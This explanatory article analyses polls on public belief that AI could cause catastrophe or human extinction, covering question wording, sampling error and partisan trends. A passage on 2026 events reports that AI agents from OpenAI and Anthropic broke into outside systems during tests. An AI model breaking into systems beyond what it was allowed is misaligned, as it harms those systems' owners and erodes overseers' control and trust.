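# Public belief that AI could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity

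## What pollsters ask, and what the first polls found in 2023

Since 2023, pollsters have regularly asked the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, threaten civilization or end the human race. Many of these polls cover only the United States. Pollsters had raised the subject before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll, half of the Americans surveyed agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue of polls that runs to January 2024.

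The published figures run from under 10% to over 80%. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, polled Americans online and estimated that 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years. In August, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, a press release from the AI Policy Institute, reported that 83% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. The two organizations asked about different things, which accounts for far more of the gap than any change in opinion or difference in whom they asked.

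### How pollsters find people, and what the margin of error leaves out

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center (2025) builds its American panel this way. It draws home addresses at random across the country, recruits people who live at them, and surveys them regularly. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. OPRE (2024), a US government research office, says they often join because an advertisement offered them money or rewards. Opt-in polls are common, and both of the large 2023 polls described below were opt-in.

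Respondents never match the population exactly, so pollsters weight their answers. If men make up 40% of a sample but 49% of adults, the pollster counts each man's answer about 1.2 times and each woman's about 0.85 times, and does the same for age, education, region and often party. Weighting corrects imbalances only in traits the pollster has measured. Gallup points out that opt-in web panels leave out people without internet access, which is a problem when the subject is a digital technology.

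The margin of error describes how far a poll's result is likely to be from the truth because of which people the pollster happened to reach. For a share *p* among *n* people chosen at random, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about three percentage points for 1,000 people and an even split. Weighting can make the margin considerably larger, as the American Association for Public Opinion Research explains in *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023).

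The formula assumes random selection, so strictly it does not apply to volunteers. Some companies instead report a "credibility interval" for opt-in polls, which rests on a statistical model, and AAPOR's *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012) warns against confusing it with the margin of error. Checking polls against known facts gives a better guide to their real error. Pew Research Center (2023) checked 28 benchmarks and found that probability panels missed by 2.6 points on average and opt-in samples by 5.8.

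Nobody can run that check on fear of AI, because no official record shows how many people fear it. Still, an error of six points, or even twelve, is small compared with a gap of more than seventy. Most of that gap comes from how the question is worded, which neither kind of interval covers.

### Four kinds of question

In a possibility question, pollsters ask whether AI could or might cause some outcome, without specifying how likely it is. For example, in May 2023 Ipsos (2023) asked whether people agreed that the uncontrollable effects of AI "could be so harmful that it may risk the future of humankind".

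Concern questions measure feeling. In the same survey, Ipsos asked "How concerned are you, if at all" about the increased use of AI. Other pollsters have asked the same kind of question about far larger outcomes. That spring, for example, the polling company YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would end the human race.

Respondents to a likelihood question say how probable the outcome is, in words or as a percentage. Rethink Priorities asked in June 2023 for the probability that the development of AI "will lead to the extinction of humanity by the year 2100".

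In a ranking question, respondents can choose only a few dangers or issues from a list that includes AI. YouGov (2025) gave Americans a list that included nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid, and asked them to pick up to three as the "most likely to cause human extinction". Some of the lowest figures for AI come from questions of this kind, including 4% in one 2023 poll.

The same person can consistently agree that AI might put humanity's future at risk, say they are somewhat concerned, put the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, and choose nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic from the list rather than AI. A newspaper could describe this person as fearful or unworried, depending on which answer it printed.

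Polls also ask about different outcomes. A catastrophe is a very large disaster that need not kill everyone, and pollsters often leave the word undefined, so each respondent decides how large a disaster counts. A threat to civilization is narrower but still vague. It suggests the collapse of governments, trade and public order, which many people might survive. In March 2023, for example, the research company Public First asked about "a breakdown in human civilization". Extinction means the death of all human beings.

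People who work on AI also commonly use the term p(doom), which means a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Because the term covers both outcomes, someone with a p(doom) of 10% may think extinction is much less likely than that. A p(doom) is easy to confuse with a poll result because both are percentages. If 61% of people agree that AI could endanger humanity, that figure is the share of people who agree, not the probability any of them had in mind.

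### The Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023

That 61% comes from the first of these polls to make large headlines. Ipsos questioned 4,415 US adults online for Reuters between 9 and 15 May 2023. It found them through its own panel, partners' panels and "river" sampling, which recruits people while they use other websites. Ipsos reported a credibility interval of 1.8 points, or 3.3 after adjusting for weighting.

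Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* reported that 61% believed AI "could threaten civilisation". The poll question referred to "the future of humankind", not civilization. Of those asked, 26% agreed strongly with the statement, 35% agreed somewhat, 22% disagreed and 17% did not know. The Hill's headline, *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* (2023), made the claim stronger by saying Americans "view" AI as a threat and omitting both original hedges, "could" and "may".

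Those hedges strongly affected the answers. In the same set of statements, 52% agreed that AI "is bad for humanity", nine points fewer than agreed that it might put humanity's future at risk. At least some people therefore accepted the more serious statement but not the milder one, which makes sense only if they took the more serious one to be about what could conceivably happen. That statement also referred to "the uncontrollable effects" of AI, as though these were already established.

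Reuters reported that 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 agreed, as did 60% of those who had voted for Joe Biden. Among Evangelical Christians, 32% agreed strongly, compared with 24% of others.

Reuters added that crime and the economy ranked higher than AI among Americans' concerns, but its evidence for this was thin. It cited 77% support for more police funding and 82% worried about a recession. The first is a policy preference, and the second came from a question about what would happen if the US government defaulted on its debt. The same questionnaire offered a fairer comparison, because Ipsos asked about five worries in identical terms. The increased use of AI concerned 68%, compared with 65% for a surge of immigration, 66% for gun violence against oneself or one's family, 69% for a debt default and 73% for the coming presidential election. Respondents could say they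 were concerned about all five without having to choose among them.

On 16 May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate panel about possible misuse of the technology and asked for regulation. The same day, Elon Musk said in a television interview that there was a chance AI "goes wrong and destroys humanity". Reuters published its poll a day later, but the interviews had ended on 15 May, so the 61% was not a response to either statement. Respondents could have heard about the open letter from earlier that spring, organized by the Future of Life Institute and signed by Musk, which demanded a six-month pause in advanced AI development. At the end of the month, the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pollsters soon began asking the public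 about that sentence.

Ipsos asked again in August 2025, using a probability sample of 4,446 adults (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025). 58% agreed that AI could risk the future of humankind and 20% disagreed, according to Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?*. Because the method and the date both changed, the three-point drop is not good evidence of a trend, but the result does suggest that the 2023 figure was not just due to polling volunteers. Lange and Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, that general concern about the increased use of AI stood at 73% in June 2026.

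### The AI Policy Institute's first poll

The AI Policy Institute launched in August 2023 with a poll of 1,001 voters, which YouGov had conducted for it online from 18 to 21 July. The institute announced that 76% believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, including 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. Its press release gave two different figures for the share who believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, 83% in the opening lines and 86% in the list of findings. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* gives 86%. The institute's home page still gave 83% in November 2026.

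The detailed answers support the higher figure. In AI Impacts' list, 28% called such an event extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely, while 7% said it was not at all likely. The first three add up to 86%. Rounding cannot account for the 83%, because it can shift a sum of three numbers by at most 1.5 points. The lower figure is unexplained, but a clerical error is a reasonable guess because the release seems to contain another one. In the release, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, but AI Impacts lists those numbers under separate questions, one split 72% to 12% and the other 82% to 8%.

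The headline figure falls to 53% without the people who answered "somewhat likely", which matters far more than the three-point difference. The 76% also includes a "somewhat" group. It combines people who were extremely (24%), very (19%) or somewhat (33%) concerned about a "threat to the existence of the human race". The institute asked about concern but reported the result as a belief about what could happen. A person may well be somewhat concerned about something they think will probably never occur.

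In its launch release, the institute described itself as a think tank founded "to advocate for ethical oversight of AI", and wrote of a need to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". On its current home page, it describes its work more neutrally as independent research and polling. None of this is a reason to think the numbers are false, since the interviewing was done by YouGov, a commercial pollster with other clients. But a sponsor can influence a poll through the choice of questions and answer options, what respondents read beforehand, and which results go into the headline.

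Three polls that summer included the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A majority agreed in all three: 70% of the institute's voters (11% disagreed), 59% in Rethink Priorities' poll (26% disagreed), and 55% in YouGov's own June survey (18% disagreed). The institute's result was 11 points above the next highest. The gap could come from the surrounding questions or from interviewing only voters, and the published figures do not separate the two.

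The statement about a catastrophic event, by contrast, is very easy to accept. It has no date, so an accident in the year 2200 would count. It also doesn't specify a size, so one respondent may picture the end of humanity and another a software fault that blacks out a few cities. Respondents rated how likely it was that AI "could" cause such an event, so someone who thinks a disaster improbable but plainly possible could honestly answer "likely". The scale, as AI Impacts records it, also had nothing between "somewhat likely" and "not at all likely", so doubters who were unwilling to rule out a catastrophe had no better option than "somewhat likely".

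In April, Rethink Priorities found that 9% of respondents thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction in the next ten years. When it extended the period to fifty years and changed nothing else, the share rose to 22%.

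## The view that most people fear an AI catastrophe and that the fear is growing

Both parts of this view are largely right for the United States, and the evidence now extends beyond one or two polls from 2023. In September 2026, several pollsters asked Americans differently worded questions about harm from AI, and each found a majority worried. Worry has also risen since late 2024 on questions that pollsters have repeated. However, concern fell before it rose, and on the longest-running question about extinction, it did not rise among conservatives.

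### Majorities in September 2026

The research company Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. Together, these make up 63%, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. Landymore reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

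Public First's result is better evidence than the AI Policy Institute's 2023 result on a "catastrophic event", because Public First asked about a definite outcome and offered an answer that fitted doubters' views. "Moderate" is still vague, since one person may use it for a 5% chance and another for 40%. "Almost certain" is also ambiguous, because both news accounts describe the destruction of humanity as something AI "could" do, and a person can be almost certain of that without expecting it to happen.

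The published margin of error is 2.2 points, which is what the formula for random samples gives for 2,064 people. It doesn't account for weighting, so the real uncertainty is larger, but it would have to be several times larger to put the majority in doubt.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released two weeks later, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The 73% total was higher than Politico's, which is not surprising, since the question asked about concern, included the hedges "could" and "potentially", and referred to a threat to survival, which need not end in extinction.

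In both polls, the majority depends on people who chose the milder answer. Without them, the share falls to 37% in the Politico poll and 38% in Quinnipiac's, still clearly more than the 22% and 25% who were doubters. An advocate of this view would do better to cite that comparison than the headline totals, because it does not depend on how respondents understood "moderate" or "somewhat."

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater worry for 52% and agents for 33%, while 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity. Many of the 73% may therefore have feared an AI catastrophe caused by terrorists or hostile governments, rather than the loss of control over AI that AI researchers warn about.

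In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This shows that worry about AI acting by itself is common, but it isn't evidence that people fear extinction, because harming people covers much less severe outcomes, including a single fatal accident.

Along with these worries, polls found support for restraint. In the Politico poll, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options on the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Quinnipiac also found that 86% favored requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

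About half of respondents to a Public First poll thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. This is evidence against the common objection that the public regards talk of extinction as hype from companies with something to sell. Landymore's conclusion that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying" goes too far, because people can think a warning is sincere but mistaken. Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

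Landymore's headline also goes too far. Public First asked how large the risk was, and someone can call a risk moderate without being terrified. In the spring of 2026, YouGov asked 1,099 Americans which words described their feelings about advances in AI and let them choose as many as they liked. "Cautious" was chosen by 54%, "concerned" by 47% and "scared" by 23%. The share who are scared may have grown since then, because the poll came before the events of the summer, but it would have had to more than double to reach a majority.

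YouGov (2026) also polled in Britain on 10 September, asking whether "artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life is a realistic or unrealistic prospect". The word "realistic" suggests more than possible but less than likely. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, a YouGov article from the same month, has a broader subject. Worry about AI's impact can mean worry about jobs or schools, so a rise in it does not establish that more Britons expect extinction.

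### YouGov's repeated question

Pollsters can show whether fear is growing only by asking the same question more than once. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are, if at all, that AI will cause the end of the human race.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed out that the question is ambiguous. Some people may report how worried they are given how likely they think extinction is, and others may report how terrible extinction would be. This makes the level of worry hard to interpret, but it matters much less for the trend, because the question was ambiguous every time it was asked.

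The 2023 figures below come from two one-day YouGov polls, one in April (YouGov, 2023) and one in November (YouGov, 2023). Nanji reported the late 2024 result in *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov (2025) published both figures for 2025, and the latest figures are from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

| Date | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Very or somewhat | People surveyed |
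|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% | 20,810 |
| 20 November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% | 1,989 |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | – | – | 36% | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% | – |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% | 1,112 |
| September 2026 | – | – | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | – |

Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024. It then rose steadily, but by June 2025 the total had only returned to its November 2023 level and was still below the first reading. The share who were very concerned that month was 16%, slightly lower than in either 2023 poll.

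A change in method could explain some of the fall. YouGov carried out each 2023 poll in a single day, while the later surveys ran for several days and included many other questions about AI, which can affect how people answer. But the dip in worry after 2023 was probably real, because Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University followed a similar path on a different question, whether AI does more harm than good. Semafor described that survey's 2026 results as a negative turn "after two years of improving attitudes".

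The rise from late 2024 to June 2025 is better supported, because YouGov used similar surveys both times. The June poll had a reported margin of error of about four points. If the earlier poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The increase was seven points, slightly more than that margin, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Responses to another question that YouGov repeated also suggest growing concern. The share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June.

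The table's figures for liberals and conservatives allow only a rough estimate of the national share in September 2026. If liberals are three in ten adults and everyone else was as concerned as conservatives, the national share would be about 49%. If moderates were somewhat more concerned than conservatives, it would be just over half. Either figure would be the highest in the series, above even April 2023. On this question wording, the claim that most people are concerned may have become true only in 2026, if it is true at all.

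### How far the fear crosses party lines

In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen 19 points among liberals and fallen one point among conservatives. Even if each poll had included only 300 liberals, random sampling would rarely produce a difference of more than about eight points, so the rise among liberals is far too large to be noise. A rise that large can produce a national trend on its own. If liberals are three in ten adults, it adds almost six points to the overall figure.

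The Politico poll shows a similar but weaker pattern. In it, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of those who had voted for Donald Trump. The Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023 found the same two percentages, but the higher one was for Trump voters. The questions differed, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the reversal fits YouGov's series.

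The partisan gap is wider on questions about AI risk in general. In a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI were "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

People who stress agreement between the parties still have good evidence. Three in five Trump voters is a clear majority, and Landymore noted that the 17% who chose "almost certain" were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters. Matt Levendusky, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said of a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center that "concern about AI is bipartisan", and called the relative lack of polarization striking when the parties divide on almost everything else. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Levendusky was describing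 the level of concern, which is high in both parties, but the change since 2023 is much more one-sided.

It is unclear why liberals' views shifted and conservatives' did not. One possible reason is who has been giving the warnings. Engagious tested arguments for AI safety policies in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). One argument in the first round was that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. President Trump's position may also matter, because it gives his supporters a reason to discount the danger. The Express Tribune reported that he has dismissed warnings about existential risk and treated AI as an economic and technological priority. Neither explanation accounts for why conservatives were at least as worried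 as liberals in 2023, unless the messengers or AI's political associations have changed since then.

The parties already differed in early 2026, when YouGov asked a similar question about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and found 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned.

### Whether the events of 2026 moved opinion

The September polls followed an unusual run of news. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The independent evaluator METR published an investigation in August. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests.

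In the week before the Politico poll, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", according to Landymore. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay calling on the leading US companies to cooperate in slowing AI development, and Musk and Altman endorsed it. The New York Times covered the essay on 12 September, the day before Public First began interviewing.

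A single poll taken after an event cannot show that the event changed opinion. That would require asking the same question shortly before and shortly after. So although Quinnipiac introduced its results as "following recent warnings about rogue AI agents", the poll does not establish that this news produced the high figures.

Quinnipiac comes closest to providing this, with a question on whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points from April 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). In September the figure was 53%. The 11-point increase came before the break-ins and the warnings, and the figure did not rise further after them.

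Gallup's 2026 survey, published in July, also shows that Americans had begun to turn against AI before the news of September 2026. Nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 36% to 47%, the largest increase in any age group. The rise in concern on YouGov's extinction question between late 2024 and June 2025 came more than a year before the September events.

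The flat Quinnipiac figure doesn't rule out a smaller effect on fear of extinction in particular, because people can decide that AI might end humanity without changing their view of how it affects their daily lives. Weak evidence suggests that concern about extinction rose during 2026. In YouGov's question about "a technology", 41% of all adults were concerned. AI is a technology, so anyone worried that AI will end the human race should also have answered yes to this broader question. If people were consistent, no more than about 41% feared extinction from AI early in the year, and the estimate of roughly half for September would be a sizeable increase. But people often answer such questions inconsistently, especially when a question does not bring AI to mind.

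A rise of this kind may not last. YouGov took the first poll in the series in April 2023, shortly after the Future of Life Institute's open letter had made news around the world, and found concern at 46%. By the end of 2024 it had dropped to 36%. Pollsters tend to ask about extinction when it is in the news, so their figures may disproportionately reflect times when worry is highest.

Polls from October 2026 show continued unease about AI in general. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). A day later, the polling center AP-NORC reported that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). At the end of the month, *Superintelligent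 AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human.

A person could give all three answers because they worry about jobs, privacy or the power of large companies, without thinking of extinction. These results make it unlikely that the public mood reversed after September, but they cannot show whether the 63% and the 73% held. Public First and Quinnipiac would have to ask their questions again in a quieter month to find out.

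## The view that the belief is weak and low among people's priorities

People who hold this view accept that most Americans tell pollsters they worry about AI, but doubt that the answers reflect much conviction. They are right that few voters treat AI as a priority and that changing a question's wording can halve or double the share who seem to expect extinction, but these facts don't show that people think the danger is small.

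### Why one poll found 53% and another 27%

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults how likely five predictions about AI were to "come true at some point in the future". For the last prediction, "AI will destroy humanity", 20% answered very likely, 34% somewhat likely, 32% not very likely and 14% not likely at all. The combined share answering very or somewhat likely was 53%, because of rounding.

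Seven months later, the figure was about half that in a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, a US magazine. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of voters polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026 thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The article doesn't give the question's exact wording, answer options or time limit, and only paying subscribers can see the full tables.

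Worry about AI was probably rising between the two polls, which makes the gap harder to explain. Polling only registered voters can't account for much of it either. Young adults register less often and fear AI more. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But if the share of young adults were five points lower among registered voters and the share of those 65 and over five points higher, the overall share who were concerned would fall by only 1.5 points.

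The questions' wording and answer options are a likelier cause. Yahoo/YouGov offered no "not sure" option for its predictions, but 13% chose "not sure" on the question just before, about AI's overall effect on humanity. If the same share had chosen it for the prediction, drawn proportionally from each answer, the 53% would have been about 46%. "Destroy humanity" is also looser than "go extinct", since some people may take it to include a ruined society with survivors.

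The answer scale could matter even more. If The Argument offered only "likely" and "unlikely", many people who would have answered "somewhat likely" may have chosen "unlikely". Its 27% is much closer to the 20% who told Yahoo/YouGov "very likely" than to the 53%.

If The Argument set a time limit, that would also have lowered its figure. In April 2023, a YouGov poll with no time limit found that 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race. Rethink Priorities found much lower shares that month, 9% within ten years and 22% within fifty. Part of the difference comes from the answer scales. Rethink Priorities counted only "moderately likely" or higher, and some of YouGov's "somewhat likely" group would probably have chosen its separate "slightly likely" option.

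The share of Americans who actually expect AI to destroy humanity is more safely estimated at 20% to 27% than at 53%, though even 20% is tens of millions of adults.

### How easily people agree

Some of Yahoo/YouGov's respondents may have agreed with whatever the pollster put forward, out of politeness or to save effort, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. Majorities of 53% to 64% called each of the poll's five predictions likely. These included that AI "will never surpass human intelligence" (61%) and that it would become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it" (63%). The two are very hard to reconcile, but their shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents called both likely. More people also thought AI likely to destroy humanity (53%) than expected it to have a mostly negative effect on humanity (47%).

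A more charitable explanation is that the respondents were consistent, since someone who gives each of two rival predictions an even chance could honestly call both "somewhat likely". If so, the 53% includes many people who were unsure, which weakens the headline nearly as much as inconsistency would.

In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 44% of respondents thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 36% thought the same of a worldwide inability to have children, and a quarter of an alien invasion. These comparisons make the figure for AI less impressive, since they suggest that some people will accept almost any danger. Still, most respondents distinguished between the dangers. Only one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes on the list, and 17% were not concerned about any.

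The direct test for acquiescence would be to give a random half of the sample the opposite statement, that AI will not destroy humanity. Neither YouGov poll did this. YouGov did check for two other effects in April 2023 and found little. In its first poll that month, the question about concern followed one that quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second, YouGov moved the quotation later, let people answer that extinction from AI was impossible, and also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction. In both polls, 46% of respondents were concerned.

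YouGov also ran a split-sample test, giving each respondent one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development at random. Support was 57% when the question contained no arguments, 61% when it cited the technology leaders' open letter, and 60% when it added the critics' reply. With roughly 333 people per version, the test could easily have missed a real difference of seven points. It also varied only the arguments, not the time limits or answer scales, which seem to matter much more when the subject is extinction.

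### What "concerned" measures

A person who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million could reasonably answer "very concerned" to YouGov's question, which mixes how likely extinction seems with how bad it would be.

In the April 2023 results, people's concern about a cause did not always match how likely they thought it was. AI ranked fifth among the nine causes by concern but seventh by likelihood. More people thought an asteroid likely to end humanity than AI, yet fewer were concerned about it (37%, against 46% for AI). While 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, only 43% were concerned about humanity ending in general. If concern simply followed probability, the second figure would be at least as high as the first, since nuclear weapons are only one way humanity could end. Naming a cause seems to raise concern by itself. YouGov attributed the gap to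 the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it.

Rethink Priorities tried to separate the two meanings by asking one question about the likelihood of extinction and another about how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. An estimated 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all, 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more.

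That is a useful correction for anyone who takes "46% concerned" to mean that half the country is deeply worried. But daily worry is a demanding standard. Rethink Priorities had no comparable figure for other dangers, and most people probably don't spend much of the day worrying about nuclear war either. The ambiguity may also have affected the total for AI less than critics suppose. YouGov found that nearly as many people thought extinction from AI was at least somewhat likely (44%) as were concerned about it (46%).

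### Where AI ranks among causes of extinction

When people have to choose between dangers, few choose AI. The table compares two American polls with two British ones. The 2023 British poll comes from YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). In the 2024 poll, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list to choose from.

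| Poll | What people did | Gave AI as an answer | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Chose one cause from a list | 4% | Nuclear war, 42% |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Chose up to three from a list | 17% | Nuclear war, 55% |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, July–August 2024 | Wrote in three causes | 9% | Climate change, 58% |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Chose up to three from a list | 16% | Nuclear war, 55% |

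In YouGov's comparison of several countries, between 9% and 16% of people placed AI among their top three threats to human survival. In the American poll, from August 2025, AI ranked fifth, behind threats including climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%), and just ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis (15%). In an Ipsos poll that same month, 58% of Americans agreed that AI could risk the future of humankind. That 58% doesn't show that the public regards AI as one of the greatest threats to human survival.

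People can rank AI below other threats and still take it very seriously. Someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of ending humanity, and nuclear war a one in eight chance, would choose nuclear war if allowed only one answer. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, 22% of respondents thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within fifty years, but only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction. At least four in five of that 22% must therefore have picked something else.

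A ranking also depends on what else people fear. In the August 2025 poll, 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Republicans had more choices left for other things. AI was chosen by 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats. A six-point gap could be due to chance in groups of that size, but Rethink Priorities found a gap in the same direction in 2023 (6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats). In Britain, the group found that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely to write in AI and among the less likely to write in climate change. It suggested that they may simply have had a space left over.

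The written answers are better evidence that the fear is shallow, because respondents had to think of AI themselves. Earlier surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, found similar shares, about 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands. People seem much more likely to choose AI when they see it on a list. A larger share of respondents named climate change in Rethink Priorities' written answers than chose it from YouGov's British list (58% against 38%), but a much smaller share named AI (9% against 17%).

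Rethink Priorities offered two explanations. People may find the idea plausible only once someone mentions it, or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. Its 2023 American poll slightly supports the second explanation. On average, respondents guessed that 18% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, twice the share who said so themselves. Some could have been hiding their own view, but people could equally be overestimating how worried others are.

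Rankings can also change quickly. In Britain, the share choosing AI from YouGov's list of dangers rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022, then to 17% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the public warnings about extinction. No other danger on the list rose between 2022 and 2023. All four polls in the table came before the AI break-ins of summer 2026, so the 16% may be out of date.

### Few voters put AI first

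The best evidence for this view is about salience, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind and how important people think it is compared with other issues. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but left AI out of their top two.

If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without putting AI in their top two priorities, only about 2% both expected extinction and prioritized AI. Roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction therefore prioritized AI, compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures approximate, but expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to have had almost no bearing on whether a voter prioritized it.

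These people probably did not all literally expect to die because of AI. Someone who expected that to happen soon would presumably rank the subject above the price of groceries. Some may have thought the danger was far in the future, or that politicians could do nothing about it. Others had probably never considered the matter and came up with an answer when the pollster asked. The magazine's headline that these voters "don't care" is too strong, since people can care about an issue without ranking it in their top two.

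*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) argues that people might believe in the danger and still not act on it because they avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to engage with information that has no connection to their own lives. It argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization, and that concern rises when the subject is a nearer harm such as losing a job. YouGov's early 2026 survey on technology in general also found more concern about nearer harms, with 84% concerned about technology's effects on misinformation and 83% about privacy, compared with 41% concerned that a technology would end the human race.

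*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts about 300 people at the largest protest held by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, with more than 1,800 signatures on one small Pennsylvania town's petition against a data center. The comparison is imperfect, because signing a petition takes far less effort than going to a protest in London. But polling also shows opposition to data centers. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cited a poll in which 72% opposed having an AI data center in their community.

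### Whether a crisis would change priorities

An issue that voters consider a low priority can suddenly become important to them. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compared AI with abortion. Polls had long shown that Americans opposed ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but it was hard to tell from them how much ending it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take "a crisis" to make AI salient in the same way.

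The comparison shows that polls can underestimate an issue while the threat is hypothetical, but it is a weaker guide to what will happen with AI. Abortion had divided the parties for decades, so angry voters knew whom to punish, but it isn't clear whom they would blame for an AI disaster. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 74% thought AI would become a more important political issue, though people can predict that without intending to vote on it.

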